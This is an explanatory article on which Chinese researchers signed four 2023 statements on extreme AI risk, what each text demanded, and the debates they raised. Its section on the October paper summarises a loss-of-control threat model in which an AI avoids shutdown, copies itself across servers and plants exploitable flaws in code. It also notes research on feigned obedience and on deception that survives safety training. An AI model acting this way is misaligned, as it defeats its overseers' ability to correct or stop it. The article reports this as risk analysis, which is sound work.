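# Chinese Scientists in the 2023 AI Extinction-Risk Statements and the First International Dialogue on AI Safety

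## Who were the Chinese scientists, and which texts did each of them sign?

In 2023, seven researchers at Chinese institutions signed one or more of four public texts about extreme risks from artificial intelligence (AI). The texts were an open letter asking for a pause in AI training, a one-sentence statement about human extinction, a policy paper with 24 authors, and a joint statement by scientists who had met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. None of the seven researchers appears to have signed all four texts, and four of them signed only one.

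The texts appeared in the year after OpenAI, an American company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute dated 22 March (the Pause letter), called on laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new model GPT-4. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind such systems, announced his departure from Google and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers, according to Shen (2023) in *对话曾毅*, an interview feature in the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao*. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published the Extinction statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading figures who had not signed the Pause letter signed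 this one, as Meyer (2023) pointed out that day in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*.

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023) and invited China despite considerable controversy. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the resulting declaration. The other two texts came out just before the summit. On 24 October, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues released *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023; the October paper), which described the dangers they expected from future systems and what companies and governments should do about them. On 31 October, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group based at the University of California, Berkeley, released the Ditchley statement. Its signatories had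 met on 18–20 October at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

### Five terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse with no recovery. The Chinese version of the Ditchley statement uses 生存性风险, literally a risk to survival. "Existential risk" is narrower than "catastrophic risk", which also covers disasters that kill a great many people but leave the survivors able to rebuild.

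*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the systems it covers keep changing. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 and is far from it now. At Bletchley, the UK government (2023) defined the term slightly differently, as "systems where we face the most urgent and dangerous risks", which makes danger part of the definition. The signatories mostly used the term to mean capable systems, and then argued that those systems were dangerous.

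*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. It differs from misuse, in which the system does what a malicious user, such as a terrorist or fraudster, wants. The texts of October 2023 raise both concerns, but readers new to the subject tend to find loss of control stranger.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which makes Chinese policy hard to interpret. The English version of the Ditchley statement has auditors checking developers' "information security and model safety", and the Chinese version uses *anquan* for both (信息安全和模型安全). An official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean keeping powerful models under human control, protecting networks from attackers, or keeping forbidden content out of a chatbot's answers. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that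 works on AI safety, often translates the word as "safety/security". One of its examples is a draft Chinese standard of 11 October 2023 on the *anquan* of generative AI. The draft's 31 risk items include violations of socialist core values, discrimination and breaches of commercial rules, and Concordia AI judged that it did not yet address frontier risks.

A *track-two dialogue* is a conversation between experts from different countries acting unofficially, meant to inform governments without binding them. (Track one is official diplomacy.) The Ditchley meeting fits this description because scientists convened it, a university group and two non-profits supported it, and one stated aim was to inform intergovernmental processes.

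### Careers and institutions

Andrew Yao (姚期智) has the greatest scientific standing of the seven. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and runs the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Graduates of the institute's undergraduate programme, the "Yao Class", join many of the country's AI start-ups and laboratories. Yao has since also become dean of Tsinghua's new College of AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) counts him among the most outspoken Chinese voices internationally on severe AI risks.

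Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) was president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, before becoming founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), a post Zhang held throughout 2023. Zhang has the most experience in the group of running a company that builds AI products.

Xue Lan (薛澜), also at Tsinghua, is a public policy scholar. Xue heads the Institute for AI International Governance, which studies how states regulate AI and advises on Chinese rules. Xue is also dean of Schwarzman College, a master's programme that takes about 80 percent of its students from outside China.

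Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua, is by far the most junior of the seven. Of the texts covered here, Zhan signed only the Extinction statement.

Zeng Yi (曾毅) directs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI and a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy. Zeng had taken part in international discussions of AI ethics and governance for years before ChatGPT. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) mentions a 2020 article that Zeng co-wrote on cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics. Zeng also sat on an expert group that advised UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency. Tsinghua I-AIIG (2026) lists Zeng as president of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance in its report on a Washington meeting where Zeng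 and Xue both spoke about existential risk.

Zhang HongJiang (张宏江) belongs to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre, but sources disagree on Zhang's post there in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the press release that carried the Ditchley statement, calls Zhang BAAI's chairman. The Chinese account by Tsinghua AIR lists Zhang as an adviser to BAAI, a distinguished visiting professor at AIR and a foreign member of the US National Academy of Engineering. BAAI later had another chairman, Huang Tiejun, so "adviser" may be the more current title.

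Gao Qiqi (高奇琦) is a political scientist and the only one of the seven who worked outside Beijing. In 2023 Gao was dean of the Political Science Institute at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai.

"Chinese scientists" is a loose label, since two of the seven, Xue and Gao, study policy and politics. Both of them, like Zeng, also held government advisory posts. Four of the seven had their main post at Tsinghua, and a fifth, Zhang HongJiang, was a visiting professor there. Singer and colleagues attribute Tsinghua's influence in this field partly to its American educational roots and its long history of working with foreign universities, which would help to explain why Western organisers found their Chinese partners in one part of Beijing. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of what Chinese AI researchers in general believed.

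### The signatures

The table sets the seven people against the four texts.

| | Pause letter (22 March) | Extinction statement (30 May) | October paper (24 October) | Ditchley statement (31 October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | No signature reported | No signature found | Co-author | Signed; co-convened the meeting |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | No signature reported | Signed | Co-author | Signed; co-convened the meeting |
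| Zeng Yi | Signed | Signed | No | Signed |
| Xue Lan | No signature reported | No signature found | Co-author | No |
| Zhang HongJiang | No signature reported | No signature found | No | Signed |
| Gao Qiqi | No signature reported | No signature found | Co-author | No |
| Zhan Xianyuan | No signature reported | Signed | No | No |

The October paper and the Ditchley statement have closed lists of 24 authors and 19 signatories, so a "No" in those columns is conclusive. The two spring texts stayed open for anyone to sign online. The Future of Life Institute has counted 31,810 signatures on the Pause letter, and a missing name there is weaker evidence that someone didn't sign. The evidence that Zeng signed is about as good as it could be, since Shen interviewed Zeng in May 2023 about the reasons for signing.

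Yao very likely never signed the Extinction statement, although a reader who knows his later warnings would probably assume he did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names three Turing Award winners among the signatories: Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman. TechNode, reporting a day after the launch, named Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhan and Zeng as the three Chinese signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists the best-known signatories first. By October 2024 these included a fourth Turing laureate, Joseph Sifakis, but Yao was not among them then or in January 2026, and CAIS would be unlikely to place China's only Turing laureate among the later names.

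This is weak evidence of how worried Yao was, because Yao signed a statement that used the words "existential risk" five months after the CAIS launch. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed a 2025 statement against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. That statement is easy to confuse with the 2023 ones, but a different organisation issued it.

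Xue did not sign the Ditchley statement. Readers are likely to assume otherwise because Xue co-wrote the October paper, which came out a week earlier and shares several names with the statement, and later signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing (March 2024) and Venice (September 2024). Of the first three IDAIS statements, Singer and colleagues credit Xue with only these two. Xue could in principle have attended the Ditchley meeting without signing, since Tsinghua AIR put the attendance at more than 20 and wrote that only some participants signed. But neither Tsinghua AIR nor CHAI mentions Xue in connection with the meeting, and there is no other known record of Xue's presence.

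The usual count of China-based signatories at Ditchley is four (Yao, Zeng and the two Zhangs). It excludes two signatories with Chinese names who worked in Europe, the physicist Yang-Hui He of the London Institute and Xin Chen, then a doctoral student at ETH Zurich.

People in China besides the seven also signed the Pause letter and the Extinction statement. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* names less prominent supporters of the Pause letter on the mainland and in Hong Kong, including Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, and Chen Yongli, founder of the start-up Edgenesis. Besides the three in TechNode's report, the Extinction statement's Chinese signatories by October 2024 included Qin Hongwei, a research director at the AI company SenseTime; Cai Hengjin, a computer scientist at Wuhan University;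 Zhang Jianyi, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute; and Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI.

### Signing, co-authoring and convening

A cell marked "Signed" can represent very different levels of commitment. Signatories of the Extinction statement agreed to one sentence that CAIS had already written, and CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. CAIS kept the text short so that people who disagreed about much else could still endorse it. Zhan's or Zhang Ya-Qin's signature therefore does not show support for a particular timetable, policy or theory of how AI might cause extinction. The Pause letter was longer and made a specific demand, but one Chinese signatory told the South China Morning Post that they supported the concerns about security but did not accept everything in the letter.

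Co-authors take on more responsibility than signatories. By co-authoring the October paper, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao endorsed its whole argument, including its recommendations to governments, and other researchers can fairly hold them to any part of it. The byline does not show how much each of them wrote, since this is a short consensus paper with 24 names. Yao's third place, straight after Bengio and Hinton, may reflect his eminence as much as the work he did.

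Bengio, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who founded CHAI, convened the Ditchley meeting, putting their own standing behind it before anyone knew what it would produce. Yao and Zhang were both from Tsinghua, which makes it hard to describe Ditchley as a Western text that some Chinese guests agreed to sign. The organising partners were all Western, namely CHAI, the Ditchley Foundation and FAR AI, a safety non-profit that also handled the press. Concordia AI, which is hardly a detached observer because its chief executive signed the Extinction statement, expected the "strong background" of the Chinese co-conveners to make the proposals more appealing in China. Yao and Zhang stayed involved in later meetings. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), a report on the fifth meeting in the series, names both alongside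 Bengio and Russell.

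## What did Chinese signatories endorse in the spring of 2023?

Signatories of the Pause letter endorsed a specific demand in a text that never uses the word "extinction." The Extinction statement warned of extinction but made no specific demand. Of the seven researchers, only Zeng is known to have signed both, so grouping them all as Chinese scientists who warned of extinction misstates several people's views.

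### The Pause letter

Nobody in China is known to have helped write the Pause letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign.

The Future of Life Institute wanted the six-month halt to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. Other AI development could continue. If laboratories could not arrange the halt quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also lists measures for governments, including new AI regulators, tracking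 of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content and liability for harm.

The letter doesn't define "more powerful than GPT-4". Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face whose work the letter cited, complained about this in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute replied to such complaints that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation, which it called a good proxy for a system's power, but it didn't propose a number.

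"Pause Giant AI Experiments" argues mainly that laboratories are racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". It then asks whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. Propaganda and unemployment are not existential risks, so someone worried only about these could still sign in good conscience.

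The best-known Chinese name among the early signatures, that of President Xi Jinping, was fake. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, drawing on the Guardian, also mentions a false signature for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly opposed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates briefly appeared near the top of the list, but Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute confirmed in Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that both signatures were fake.

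The institute said that people had shared the letter on social media before its release date, and that some had maliciously added names. It then improved its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list, but not for the thousands further down. An interview is therefore much better evidence than the list for a lesser-known Chinese signatory.

### Why Chinese signatories backed a pause

Zeng's reasons, as Shen recorded them in May, were mostly about preparation. Companies were all building large models, but few talked about how to prevent the risks. Generative AI was developing so fast that potential risks could become real within weeks. Zeng therefore thought a six-month pause was necessary and better than no preparation, but doubted it would give people enough time to think the risks through and guard against them. Zeng also considered AI as important a problem as climate change,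 and possibly more urgent. These were Zeng's personal views, and there was no Chinese consensus on a pause. In a survey that Zeng helped run that April, about a third of 566 respondents supported a pause and nearly as many opposed one, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023).

Zeng supported the letter's request for different reasons, and he does not seem to have shared its picture of AI. The Future of Life Institute wrote of "ever more powerful digital minds", while Zeng told Shen that present AI only seems intelligent and has no real understanding. He worried that people were giving responsibility to a tool that cannot bear it.

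The South China Morning Post interviewed several less prominent signatories in early April, and their reasons were even more varied. The fullest text of the article is Communications Today's reprint, *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*. Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, backed the letter's points about security but did not accept all of it. Zhang hoped for a better way to coordinate the development of large language models across big companies, and expected the models to raise productivity and destroy many jobs.

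Zhao Yaxiong, chief executive of the software start-up Tricorder Observability, had noticed people using ChatGPT to grade research papers about chatbots and called this a dangerous sign that AI was already judging human work. Alfonso Ngan was concerned about teaching. The University of Hong Kong was asking students not to use ChatGPT for a semester while it worked out a policy, and Ngan stressed that this was not a permanent ban.

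None of these three talked about extinction in the interviews, though Cai Hengjin, the Wuhan computer scientist, came closest. Cai thought people had only a couple of years left before AI exceeded their expectations, and warned against simply praying that a smarter AI would have compassion for humans. Cai suggested using that time to evolve alongside AI "in the metaverse" and coach it to be good, which is quite different from anything in the letter.

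Sympathy for a pause also extended a little beyond the known signatories. In May, Xue's institute, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, posted Russell's case for the pause on its website as *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023). Russell sat on the institute's academic committee, so the post may reflect that connection as much as agreement. Nobody has reported that Xue signed.

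### Would a pause have helped China?

The Pause letter made some people suspicious of the motives behind it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among those who argued that a pause would only benefit China. Firstpost, an Indian news site, published remarks by Cai and other signatories under a headline about Musk and China having an ulterior motive.

This suspicion seems a weak explanation for why these people signed. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, put Chinese companies about two years behind GPT-4, according to China Daily (2023). If Zhou was right, a six-month pause would have closed about a quarter of the gap. The Future of Life Institute also said six months was too short for others to catch up. Zhou did want China to catch up, and he drew the more natural conclusion that it was too early to worry about risks and that China should build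 its own large model. Fortune (2023) also reported that Beijing was drafting rules in April that seemed likely to hold back its own chatbot companies, which is a further difficulty for Schmidt's argument.

Zhou estimated that no Chinese laboratory was close to training anything more powerful than GPT-4. If so, the pause would not have held back Chinese developers at first, and Chinese academics who signed were in effect asking developers in other countries to stop.

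No major laboratory paused. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a broader demand, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories in its newsletter soon afterwards. Zhang Ya-Qin signed the statement, so Zhang's apparent absence from the Pause letter probably doesn't reflect an objection in principle to stopping.

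### The Extinction statement

The Extinction statement is 22 words long, with no preamble or list of recommendations. Its signatories hold that reducing the chance of AI wiping out humanity "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as the two examples.

The Center for AI Safety published a short statement to make it easier for people to voice worries about the most severe risks in public. It also wanted to create "common knowledge", a game theory term for something that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows. Suppose that fifty researchers each worry privately about extinction but expect their colleagues to find the worry ridiculous. They all stay silent, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. A public list of names can end this silence without changing anyone's opinion about AI.

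On this reasoning the names matter more than the wording, and names from China probably matter a lot, since American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances to learn what the other side privately thinks. The order of the list suggests that the organisers agreed. On 31 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety listed Zhang Ya-Qin seventh, Zeng twelfth and Zhan thirteenth. Zhan, an assistant professor, appeared well ahead of Russell and of Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning. That order doesn't reflect scientific standing, so presumably the centre wanted readers to see Chinese names early. Its press release also listed "AI professors from Chinese universities" among the notable signatories, without naming any.

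The Center for AI Safety's checks at launch prevented the problem with fake names that the Pause letter had. People who sign later must fill in a web form and answer a verification email, and the centre warns them that their names may not appear immediately.

TechNode counted more than 370 signatories on 31 May, so the three Chinese experts it named made up less than one percent of the list. It did not mention Brian Tse of Concordia AI, whose name was already on the list that day, or two philosophers at universities in Hong Kong.

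The number of Chinese signatories grew slowly. Besides Cai, Qin Hongwei and Zhang Jianyi, later additions include Zhang Hongyi, a research scientist at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC. ByteDance has researchers in several countries, and the list doesn't show where Zhang Hongyi worked. By January 2026 the centre had moved Graylin and Zhang Jianyi into the top twenty names. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are also near the top, but no head of a leading Chinese AI developer appears among the hundreds of names the centre displays first.

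### What does the sentence commit a signatory to?

A signatory accepts that AI poses some risk of human extinction and that reducing this risk deserves priority worldwide. The word "alongside" puts extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, but a signatory can still think it much less likely than either. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's press release went further, describing the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had agreed only to the sentence itself.

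Signing the statement did not commit anyone to a particular probability of extinction. Someone who put the chance at one in two could sign it, but so could someone who put it at one in a thousand, because with eight billion people alive that is still an expected loss of eight million lives, enough to justify a global priority. A signature therefore doesn't show that the signatory expects a catastrophe.

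The sentence also covers more than one kind of danger, so Zeng and the centre could agree on it while worrying mainly about different systems. The press release was about "advanced, future AI systems", whereas Zeng was more concerned about AI of the present kind. In the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), an essay that the *Global Times* published on 4 June, Zeng accepted that superintelligence might one day threaten human survival. But Zeng found present AI more pressing because a system that does not understand life and death could make a lethal mistake, and people might not notice in time.

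Because the statement proposed no policy, critics of the Pause letter could also sign it. Altman, as Meyer noted, had faulted that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He then signed the one-sentence statement, which had far less nuance and did not call for a pause.

### Did brevity make agreement possible, or just cheap?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, defended the short text, saying that longer statements can bury their core message and that people object to small details. Some evidence from outside China supports this. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, objected in March when the Pause letter cited her research, telling Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make existential threats worse, but by 31 May her name was on the Extinction statement.

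Leaving policy out of the Extinction statement probably mattered more for agreement between countries than keeping it short. A moratorium raises the question of which country would lose by it, a question the statement avoids. The statement also contains neither "safety" nor "security", so Chinese readers don't have to guess which one *anquan*, the Chinese word for both, refers to.

The seven researchers' signatures support this only in part. One is known to have signed the Pause letter and three signed the Extinction statement, so dropping the call for a pause may have brought in Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan. But Yao, Xue, Gao and Zhang HongJiang do not appear to have signed even the one-sentence Extinction statement, and in October each endorsed a much longer text with policies in it. Length can't have deterred them in May. Perhaps the centre never asked them, or perhaps they preferred texts that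 they or their close colleagues had helped to shape.

The less flattering reading is that people signed because they had nothing to lose. Meyer thought this was true of the company leaders, because the missing detail let them advertise the power of their technology without limiting their future options. The Chinese academics had no such options to protect, but signing may have hurt their reputations. Zeng's essay reads like a reply to critics, which suggests that some people objected. In it, Zeng assured readers that neither text was meant to impede AI, admitted that perhaps only a minority had signed so far, and predicted that the majority would eventually join.

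The signatories' later actions are better evidence of commitment than their signatures. Zhang Ya-Qin later co-authored the October paper and co-convened the Ditchley meeting. Zeng had already gone well beyond the sentence in his essay, where he called for extreme stress tests of AI systems and a global AI safety committee in which every country would take part. He later told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Zhan's single signature shows little beyond agreement with the sentence.

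### Whose interests did the sentence serve?

Some critics in 2023 thought the Extinction statement mainly helped AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated an argument by its columnist Brian Merchant that talk of AI's terrifying power is good marketing for someone in Altman's position. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer, called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign was linked to AI executives' requests for regulation. Social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation before and were then included when lawmakers wrote the rules. The centre did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funding.

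Others objected that the focus on extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as propaganda and bias. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the "real harms" companies do in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

The centre had called dealing with present harms crucial in its press release. Hendrycks argued there that governments and companies should also prepare for worse, since the public had not been paying attention to pandemics before COVID-19. This is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the critics' point that public attention is limited, and Hendrycks offered no evidence that there was enough for both. Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner who signed the statement, had something to lose if there wasn't. He told Meyer that, having seen the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, he was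 always hopeful that people might deal with one of these challenges in time. The press release contains no reply to the charge about marketing.

That charge does not fit the Chinese academics well. Zeng described current AI as "merely an information processing tool that seems intelligent", a description that would not help sell it. He wanted the statement to resonate first with developers, who had an obligation to make their systems safe. Zhang Ya-Qin is the one with a background in industry, but he had already left Baidu for Tsinghua, and as a dean there he was not going to gain influence over policy in Washington.

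The Chinese signatories had professional interests. Academics who study AI risk gain standing, and perhaps funding, when governments take the risk seriously, and Zeng directed both a centre for AI ethics and governance and a Center for Long-term AI. It would be inconsistent to consider Altman's incentives for signing but not theirs, though the same reasoning applies to academics who specialise in present harms.

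The complaint about distraction doesn't apply to Zeng either, because Zeng's essay includes present harms among the possible causes of extinction, such as disinformation, AI that exploits human prejudice and hostility, and lethal autonomous weapons. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan are not known to have published a comparable explanation that spring, so it is hard to tell whether they saw any trade-off between addressing present harms and preventing extinction.

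## What did the October 2023 paper with four Chinese co-authors argue?

The October paper included the reasoning and policy proposals that the Extinction statement had left out. Its 24 authors, among them Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao, argued that AI might outperform people in many critical fields within a decade or two. They thought nobody yet knew how to keep such systems under control, and they wanted governments to prepare to license or pause the systems' development.

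### Why progress might continue

Bengio and colleagues began by noting that in 2019 the language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten. Four years later, AI systems were writing software, producing photorealistic scenes and helping to steer robots.

One reason to expect more of this was that technology companies had enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) gave the supporting figures in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, their revision of the paper for the journal *Science*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, held $113.8 billion at the end of 2022. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million, and Altman had spoken of more than $100 million for the whole process. On Altman's figure, a run a thousand times as expensive would have used up nearly all of Alphabet's cash, so a company could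 just about pay for the top of the range but would probably choose to spend less.

AI was also speeding up its own development, because developers increasingly used AI assistants for programming and data collection. The authors saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. AI had already overtaken people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold, and a program can work faster than a person and run in millions of copies.

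The authors concluded that people "must take seriously the possibility" of AI outperforming humans across many critical domains by the end of the next decade. They admitted that current systems lacked important capabilities and that they did not know how long these would take to develop. Like the Extinction statement, the paper committed nobody to a particular probability, which presumably made it easier for 24 people to agree on.

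### How an AI system could escape correction

Several of the harms in the paper could happen even if AI systems did what they were told. AI could amplify social injustice, weaken people's shared understanding of reality and help criminals or terrorists operate on a large scale. A few powerful actors could use it for automated warfare, customised mass manipulation and "pervasive surveillance". The authors named no country here, but it is notable that four scholars at Chinese institutions co-authored a warning about surveillance.

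The argument about loss of control concerns autonomous AI, meaning systems that can plan, act in the world and pursue goals. GPT-4 was not autonomous in this sense, but people had quickly adapted it to browse the web, run chemistry experiments and use other software. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous system ends up with a goal that people don't want it to have. A malicious person could put the goal there on purpose. A well-meaning developer could do it by accident, since nobody knew how to align AI behaviour reliably with complex values, and a company in a race may neglect expensive safety tests.
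2. The system pursues this goal by means that people would reject. Money, human trust and influence over decision-makers are useful for almost any goal. So is avoiding shutdown, because a system that people have switched off can't finish its task.
3. If the system is good enough at hacking, manipulation and planning, it can put itself out of reach. It could copy itself across servers around the world, as computer worms do, or plant security flaws in code that it helps to write and exploit them later.
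4. People then find that intervening no longer works, and the harms escalate.

The authors also thought people might simply hand control to AI. If two companies use AI to make decisions and only one pays staff to check each decision, that company will be slower and more expensive, so it may have to check less or lose to its competitor. Governments and militaries face the same pressure. This version of the argument doesn't require deceptive or power-seeking AI, so it is harder to dismiss as science fiction.

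"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" ended its argument with the warning that unchecked AI advancement could culminate in a large-scale loss of life and of the biosphere, and in "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity". This is the least developed step. The paper explained at some length why people might be unable to stop an AI system, but much less about why it would then kill everyone. The closest it came was a remark that AI systems in open conflict could threaten with or use autonomous or biological weapons. It gave no probability, and a co-author who doubted that literal extinction would follow could still have accepted the wording, because it includes "marginalization".

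Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the evidence for the earlier steps was also mostly theoretical, listing feigned obedience among the failures that researchers had seen "only in theoretical models". By May 2024 they could change this to "theory or lab experiments", citing new work on language models whose deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training.

### The demands and their conditions

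The authors wanted breakthroughs on five research problems, at least some of which they did not expect to disappear as AI became more capable:

- Capable systems can exploit weak oversight, for example by producing false but convincing answers.
- AI behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.
- Its decisions are opaque, so developers can only test large models by trial and error.
- Dangerous abilities sometimes come to light only during training or well after release.
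- Future systems may fail in ways that researchers have so far only predicted, such as feigning obedience.

The policy demands in the first version differ considerably in scope, and a summary that omits the conditions makes the paper look more drastic than it was.

| Demand | Who would act | Conditions in the first version |
|---|---|---|
| At least one third of AI research and development budgets for safety and ethical use | Major technology companies and public funders | None beyond the restriction to major companies and public funders |
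| Model registration, incident reporting, whistleblower protections, monitoring of supercomputer use | Regulators | No undue hurdles for small and predictable models; closest scrutiny for the frontier |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as self-replication, hacking or help with pandemic pathogens | Regulators, with access to the models | Before deployment, for advanced systems |
| Legal liability | Frontier developers and owners | Only for harms that they could reasonably foresee and prevent |
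| Licensing, pauses, access controls, security against state-level hackers | Governments | Only for exceptionally capable future models, until adequate protections are ready; pauses only in response to worrying capabilities |
| "If-then" commitments to specific safety measures if specific dangerous capabilities appear | Major AI companies | Detailed, open to independent scrutiny, and meant to bridge the time until regulation |

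The October paper proposed that governments hold the power to pause in reserve, for systems that did not exist yet, whereas the Pause letter requested an immediate halt. This may be part of why Yao, Xue and Gao could endorse the proposal, though none of them is known to have explained the choice. The trigger for a pause was vague because the paper did not define "worrying capabilities" beyond the examples it gave for testing.

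The demand that one third of budgets go to safety and ethical use attracted the most attention, and Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023) opened with it. The Ditchley statement has a similar minimum. The authors did not derive the figure from anything. They described it as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but a company that spent one third on safety could still spend two thirds on capabilities. "Safety and ethical use" is also a broad category, and a company could presumably meet much of the requirement with work on bias or content filters that does little about loss of control.

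Licensing drew the sharpest objection. TIME reported that some developers and commentators warned it would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio called this a "completely false argument", because only companies building the largest models would need a licence. Russell pointed out that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of cafes and restaurants still open every year.

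Bengio's reply seems right for start-ups with small models, but it is less complete for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, because that company would need a licence too. Still, the authors expected frontier systems to require billion-dollar supercomputers, so the cost of a licence would probably be a small part of what keeps newcomers out. Russell's comparison is weaker because a new cafe doesn't have to match the world's largest restaurant chain.

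TIME judged that the recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a May 2023 survey of experts. If so, the paper mattered largely because of who wrote it. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist who had signed neither of the spring texts, told TIME that he preferred the paper's cautiously optimistic tone to the alarm of the earlier letters. Yao, Xue and Gao may also have preferred that tone.

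### What changed in the *Science* version

*Science* published the revised article by Bengio and colleagues on 20 May 2024, the day before a second AI summit opened in Seoul. The title changed from "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" to "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, had joined, bringing the number of authors to 25. A post about the article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, still lists the earlier 24.

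The revision exists as a printed journal article and a longer author's version, which keeps some passages that the article omits. In one, the authors refused to choose between addressing present harms, such as misinformation and discrimination, and preparing for future ones. Since they kept this passage in the longer version, they probably cut it from the article for space, not because they had changed their minds.

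The demands on developers became much stronger between 2023 and 2024. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", the October 2023 paper, called for regulators to have access to advanced systems before deployment. The 2024 version, "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", called for outside auditors to have on-site access from the start of development, with a full view of a model's inner workings and permission to train it further. It also moved the burden of proof to developers of frontier AI, who would have to present a "safety case", as companies already do in aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay within acceptable limits. The reason given was that tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that it lacks one.

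Another addition was policies that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. This is a sensible way around disagreement about timelines, because someone who expects slow progress loses little by accepting a strict rule that they think won't apply for decades.

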